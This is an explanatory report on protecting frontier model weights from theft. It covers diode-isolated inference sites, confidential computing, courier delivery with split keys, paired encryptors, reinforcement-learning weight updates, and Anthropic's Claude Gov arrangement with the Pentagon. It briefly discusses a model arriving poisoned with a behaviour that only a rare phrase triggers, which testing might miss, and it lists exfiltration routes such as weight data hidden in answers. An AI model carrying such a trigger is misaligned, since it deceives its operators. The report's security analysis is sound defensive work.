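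A one-terabyte model crosses a 10-gigabit inward diode in 13 minutes, although getting it out of the training site is a separate problem. If the new model has the same architecture as the old one, the existing software only has to load the new weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader for their own system so that one approved program can run many models. A new architecture could still require new code and another round of testing. If a company released a model every 60 days and approval took six weeks, the site's users would spend 42 of every 60 days on the previous model.

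Restricted physical access delays hardware repairs, but a small site could manage. A million 500-token answers a day come to 5,800 tokens per second, which three chips could generate at the speed used in earlier examples. The site would need more chips to handle long prompts and busy hours and to hold a one-terabyte model in memory, but 100 would probably be plenty. At the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, 100 chips would have one or two failures a month, so a few spares would last between visits.

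### Who could use such a site

RAND recommends these data centers for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments, and acknowledges that the restrictions limit general use. Intelligence analysts are the easiest users to serve because they mostly need text, already work in secure offices and can usually wait a minute for an answer.

Emergency response is a less suitable use because Comer and Young accept interruptions in service, and responders need a model most during a disaster. Their presentation doesn't name RAND's design, which may differ on this point. A second site could help, as could a less sensitive model on ordinary servers that takes over during an interruption.

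RAND says that companies can build these sites today with proven technologies, and it recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. Two years earlier it had thought SL5 unachievable, but securing these sites is a much narrower task than protecting a whole AI company because it leaves out training and research. RAND's claim that proven technologies are enough is believable for the gateway, since governments have certified diodes that are fast enough for text and the programs on either side can be short enough to verify.

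It is harder to believe for the model hall, where commercial chips run firmware that the company may be unable to inspect. A verified release desk limits how much data hostile firmware could send out through the planned link, but guarding against a radio transmitter hidden in a server would require shielding and inspection.

### The alternative for connected servers

A company that can't accept these restrictions can use confidential computing on servers that stay connected to the internet. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a chip whose memory the rest of the machine can't read, including its operating system. In the design by Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, the weights get there as follows:

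1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. The TEE loads the serving program, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code.
3. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and a new public key.
4. The key server checks both the signature and the fingerprint, then encrypts the weights' key so that only this TEE can read it.
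5. The TEE decrypts the weights and begins answering prompts.

A cloud administrator with full control of the machine then sees only encrypted data, while customers still have streaming, tools and quick updates. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring this to production, as are Amazon and Anthropic.

The serving program still has to read prompts from strangers, so a bug in it could give an attacker the decrypted weights on a machine with an internet connection. The key server is another weak point, because an attacker who took over the company's cloud account could change one rule and have the key released to a different program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave the connections between AI chips out of their analysis, although a large model has to run on many chips.

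Physical attacks are the biggest gap in TEEs' protection for a company worried about attacks by states. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), TEEs have trended toward low overhead even when that weakens physical resistance, so customers have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) states that TEEs provide no isolation against physics-based attacks. Gekker and colleagues write that current TEEs aren't built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

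| Attack | TEE on a connected server | Isolated site with diodes |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator copies the memory | Gets encrypted data | Has to enter the site |
| A bug in the software that reads prompts | May expose the weights to the internet | Attacker still has to get past the release desk |
| Somebody probes the chips by hand | Weak protection | Guards and restricted access |
| Hostile software hides weight data in answers | No protection | The cap and replay checks slow it down |

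Isolation and confidential computing work well together. RAND's 2024 report strongly recommended confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, provided that the TEE resists physical attacks, the encryption key never leaves it, and the company audits and signs the code. A technician who walked out of an isolated site with a drive would then have only encrypted weights, without the key, which would still be in the TEE.

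## Moving trained weights to other sites

To supply an inference site like the one RAND proposes, a company has to send the finished model out of the enclave where it trained it, even though the diodes, guards and caps are there to keep that file in. Under RAND's 2024 limits, a two-terabyte model would take 40 months to leave at 50 gigabytes a month, and it would fill 100 discs because no disc may hold more than a hundredth of the weights. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues allow transfers too large for an enclave's cap but require them to travel on encrypted physical media.

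### A drive in a locked case

Companies already deliver weights by hand. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative with armed security brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases. In late August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The journey probably took up only a small part of the three months between the delivery and the announcement.

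The SL5 Standard asks for "appropriate physical safeguards" on such a trip and leaves the company to choose them. For operations on the weights, it suggests split knowledge, which means that no single person knows the whole encryption key. A delivery could go like this:

1. Two custodians of the weights each generate a random 256-bit number, and a machine in the enclave combines the numbers into a key.
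2. The machine encrypts the weights, writes them to a drive and signs a list of the files with a fingerprint for each. At 5 gigabytes per second, writing two terabytes takes about seven minutes.
3. Two couriers carry the drive to the other site in a sealed case. The custodians stay behind with their numbers.
4. Staff at the other site check the seal and the fingerprints, then report that the drive has arrived.
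5. The custodians send their numbers by separate routes, and the receiving machine rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights.

The machine combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. With four bits, 1011 and 0110 give the key 1101. Someone who knows only 1011 learns nothing about the key, because all 16 possible keys are still equally likely. The two numbers together take up 64 bytes, which would fit under any cap. If the case disappears on the way, the custodians erase their numbers so that a thief can't decrypt the two terabytes of data.

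A guide from the contractor Precision Federal recommends that the receiving site recompute every fingerprint, check the signature and run a small set of test questions before using a new model. The fingerprints can't reveal tampering before the company signed the files, and a few test questions are unlikely to reveal a carefully hidden change.

The encrypting machine is the riskiest part of the procedure because it reads the unencrypted weights and writes terabytes to a drive that then leaves the building. A malicious program on it could encrypt the weights with a key the attacker knows, and the drive would look no different. Encryption with a given key and starting value always produces the same output, so a second machine from another supplier could repeat the encryption with the custodians' key and compare every byte before the case is sealed.

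Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can prove their identity and the firmware they are running. The sender could then release the key only to those chips, as in confidential computing, so nobody at the destination would handle it. Current chips don't fully meet this standard. For example, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the ordinary processor next to them.

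A courier who takes a day to deliver a two-terabyte drive moves data at an average of 185 megabits per second. Carrying 50 of these drives would raise the average to over 9 gigabits per second, close to the speed of a certified diode. Volume is therefore not a problem, but the receiving site has none of the data until the courier arrives.

### Two encryptors on one link

A 100-gigabit link could carry the same model in 160 seconds. The SL5 Standard allows encrypted links between the facilities of its outer network. Data leaving a site passes through two encryptors in sequence, each from a different supplier, and the receiving site removes the two layers in reverse order. An attacker who breaks the outer layer still can't read the data, because the inner layer encrypts it too. This follows an NSA rule for classified data.

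As with a guard's two filters, the second device adds much less protection if both share a flaw, for example because their manufacturers use the same chip or encryption software. A careful buyer would ask where each manufacturer gets its parts.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether several encryptors in a row can secure a long link against a state. A company can guard both ends of a link but not a thousand kilometers of fiber between them. A state could tap the fiber and record the encrypted traffic, then spend years looking for a flaw or trying to steal the keys. Encryptors that create new keys often and erase the old ones limit what a stolen key would reveal, and an old model may be worth less by the time the state can decrypt it.

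An attacker can also use the fiber to send data to the outer encryptor. If that encryptor has a bug in how it handles packets, the attacker could take it over and then attack the inner one. A drive carried in a case avoids this risk because it can't receive packets in transit.

The standard requires each encryptor to meet the third of four levels in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. Government agencies and their contractors can also get Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies to stricter requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the third level is enough. They also haven't settled how to provide backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail. A link has two encryptors at each end, and if each of the four were out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the link would be down for about 14 days a year.

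A fast link between sites doesn't help deliver the weights under the standard. Enclaves can't connect directly to one another, so the weights would first have to move to the outer network under the cap, which would take the same 40 months at RAND's allowance. Any enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if encrypted, also has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, which is practical between neighboring buildings but not between cities.

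A company could ask for an exception and connect two enclaves only during a delivery. For a monthly release, the link would need to be live for 160 seconds, or about 0.006 percent of the month. This would save one day of courier time on a model that might have taken months to train.

### Commercial models on classified networks

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* states that these models refuse less often when working with classified material. A person quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) said the models can run in top secret environments.

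Much of what is public about the arrangement came out in court. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, after the two disagreed over limits on military use, and the company sued. In its March complaint, Anthropic described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. In August the court decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how a model gets in:

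- Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors and takes no further part in running it.
- The cloud provider and the Pentagon each test every new model before approving it for use.
- The approved model doesn't change. An update means replacing it with a newly trained one.
- Anthropic can't reach the model, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts.

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had told an appeals court it had no "kill switch". Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

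No regular schedule for replacing the models appears to be public. Each replacement is a complete model that has to be tested, so waiting a day for a courier would make little difference.

The arrangement mainly protects the government's secrets, since the prompts and answers stay on its network. The guards and vetting that protect everything else there also protect Anthropic's weights. But Anthropic gives up most of the defenses a company could use at its own site. It can't count the bytes leaving the servers or replay a sample of answers, and would have to rely on its customer to discover and report a theft.

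The Pentagon, by contrast, worried that the company would harm the customer. It first argued that Anthropic might alter or switch off Claude during an operation, and later only that a future version might arrive poisoned. The court found no basis for suspecting sabotage and noted that the government hadn't explained in the record why testing each new model would be insufficient. The tests give a model realistic prompts and compare its answers with expected behavior. They would catch many faults but could miss a behavior that only a rare phrase triggers, whichever company supplied the model.

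Confidential computing could protect both the model developer's secrets and the customer's. NVIDIA proposes a version for customers' own data centers, in which a key server unlocks the developer's weights only for approved software, and the customer controls the model's inputs and where its outputs go. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer and customer agree beforehand on the software, the permitted network paths, the logs and the rules for releasing keys.

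On a classified network, the machine couldn't contact a key server at the developer's office. Either the key server would have to be inside the network, run by someone both the developer and the government trusted, or couriers would have to bring the key. The government would also have physical possession of the chips, and physical attacks are the main weakness of confidential computing.

### New weights every few minutes

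Couriers can deliver weights for a monthly release, but they are too slow for reinforcement learning. The chips that write practice answers (the generators) need new weights each time the chips that do the training (the trainer) adjust them. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes two ways to schedule these updates. In synchronous training, the generators sit idle until each new version arrives. In asynchronous training, they keep using the old version while the new one arrives, so some answers come from an outdated model.

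*FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reports sending about 260 gigabytes of weights to six groups of generators after every step. Each update took 15 to 18 seconds, most of it spent collecting, converting and loading the weights. The network could deliver the data to a receiving machine in about 0.7 seconds. A single 100-gigabit link to another site would take about 21 seconds to carry the same data.

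Larger models need more than one such link. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes software that updates trillion-parameter models in 1.3 seconds, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for earlier software. It sends the weights from 256 chips used for training to 128 used for generation. At one byte per parameter, the weights total a terabyte, and moving them in 1.3 seconds takes at least 6.2 terabits per second, or 62 links of 100 gigabits per second.

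Newer methods send only what has changed. Training keeps a precise copy of each weight, but the generators use a copy rounded to 16 bits, and most adjustments are too small to change the rounded copy. In the usual 16-bit format, the next value above 0.5 is about 0.5039. If each step adds a millionth to a weight of 0.5, the rounded copy stays the same for nearly 2,000 steps.

*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that about 99 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same from one update to the next. Sending only the changed values and their positions made updates 32 to 54 times smaller, or 60 to 101 times smaller with lossless compression. The generators ended up with exactly the same weights as a full update would have given them.

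*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary internet connections and links between data centers, at 15 to 800 megabits per second. Its updates were 79 times smaller than the full weights. At that ratio, each update to the 260-gigabyte model would be 3.3 gigabytes and would take 33 seconds to send at 800 megabits per second, or 29 minutes at 15. The sender also supplies a fingerprint of the complete new weights, so the receiver can tell if an earlier update went missing.

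These savings make distant generators practical for a company that trusts its network, but the traffic is still too large for an enclave's cap. If a two-terabyte model's updates shrink a hundredfold, each is 20 gigabytes, and RAND's monthly allowance would cover two. With an update every five minutes, the trainer would send out 5.8 terabytes a day. The updates also consist of real weights, so a thief who had stolen last month's model could use them to keep that copy up to date.

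The generators therefore have to be in the same enclave as the trainer, which requires a larger building. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system with two to three times as many generating chips as training chips. At that ratio, a trainer with 10,000 chips would need an enclave for 30,000 to 40,000 chips in total. The Laguna team's generators belonged to a fleet that also served customers, and an isolated company would have to separate the generators used for training from the chips that serve customers.

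### Training at several sites

Spreading the training over several sites is even harder. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their adjustments after every step. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one set of adjustments takes up two terabytes. Moonshot's run had about 231,000 steps. If two sites exchanged a full set after each step over a 100-gigabit link, the exchanges alone would take about 14 months.

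Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make such training infeasible. They mention one "speculative" alternative, reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange adjustments once a day on physical media. If a run like Moonshot's took 60 days, each site would complete about 3,850 steps between deliveries, and the sites' models would drift apart. Nobody knows how well a frontier model would train this way.

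A company could instead keep the trainer at one site and send its weights by courier to generators at another. The second enclave would have its own cap, so large batches of answers might have to return by courier too. With a day's travel each way and an update every five minutes, the weights that produced the answers would be at least 576 updates old by the time the answers reached the trainer.

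The table shows the average speed each kind of traffic needs for a two-terabyte model. The last column shows how quickly a thief could remove the whole model if a company raised its cap to that speed.

| Traffic | Amount | Average speed | Time to remove 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly release | 2 TB a month | 6.2 Mb/s | 30 days |
| Daily exchange between training sites | 2 TB a day | 185 Mb/s | 1 day |
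| Reinforcement learning, reduced updates | 20 GB every 5 minutes | 533 Mb/s | 8.3 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, full updates | 2 TB every 5 minutes | 53 Gb/s | 5 minutes |

Even the monthly release needs 40 times RAND's allowance, so the company can keep a much tighter cap on the network if it sends the release by courier.

### More sites, more copies

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so every site that holds one adds to the risk. If each site had a 2 percent chance per year of having its copy stolen, independently of the others, a company with five sites would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one theft within a year, and a company with 20 sites would have about a 33 percent chance.

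Sites are rarely equally secure, and one weak site can add more risk than all the others combined. If nine sites each have a 1 percent chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is about 9 percent. Adding a tenth site with a 20 percent chance raises the total to 27 percent. Sites abroad may be especially exposed, because local operators or governments with access to the machines may be able to extract the weights, as the Mercatus Center warns. The SL5 Standard tries to prevent weak sites by requiring every facility to meet the full standard.

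Each new site is expensive to staff because two people with the highest clearance have to be present in a secure area at all times. If each person works 40 hours a week, covering all 168 hours takes at least nine people per site, before holidays and sick leave, and a foreign state could try to recruit any of them.

Deliveries also create more copies of the weights. A company that sent a new model to ten sites every month would ship 120 drives a year, and each site would also have an old model to delete. Staff should wipe the drives after use, but the custodians can protect any drive that staff forget to wipe by erasing their halves of the key as soon as the weights are installed.

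The simplest precaution is to open fewer sites and let more people share each one. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at three laboratories, so two of the three don't need their own copy of the weights. Distance is seldom a good reason to add a site if the model produces only text, because light in a fiber travels 10,000 kilometers and back in about a tenth of a second, far less time than the model takes to write an answer.
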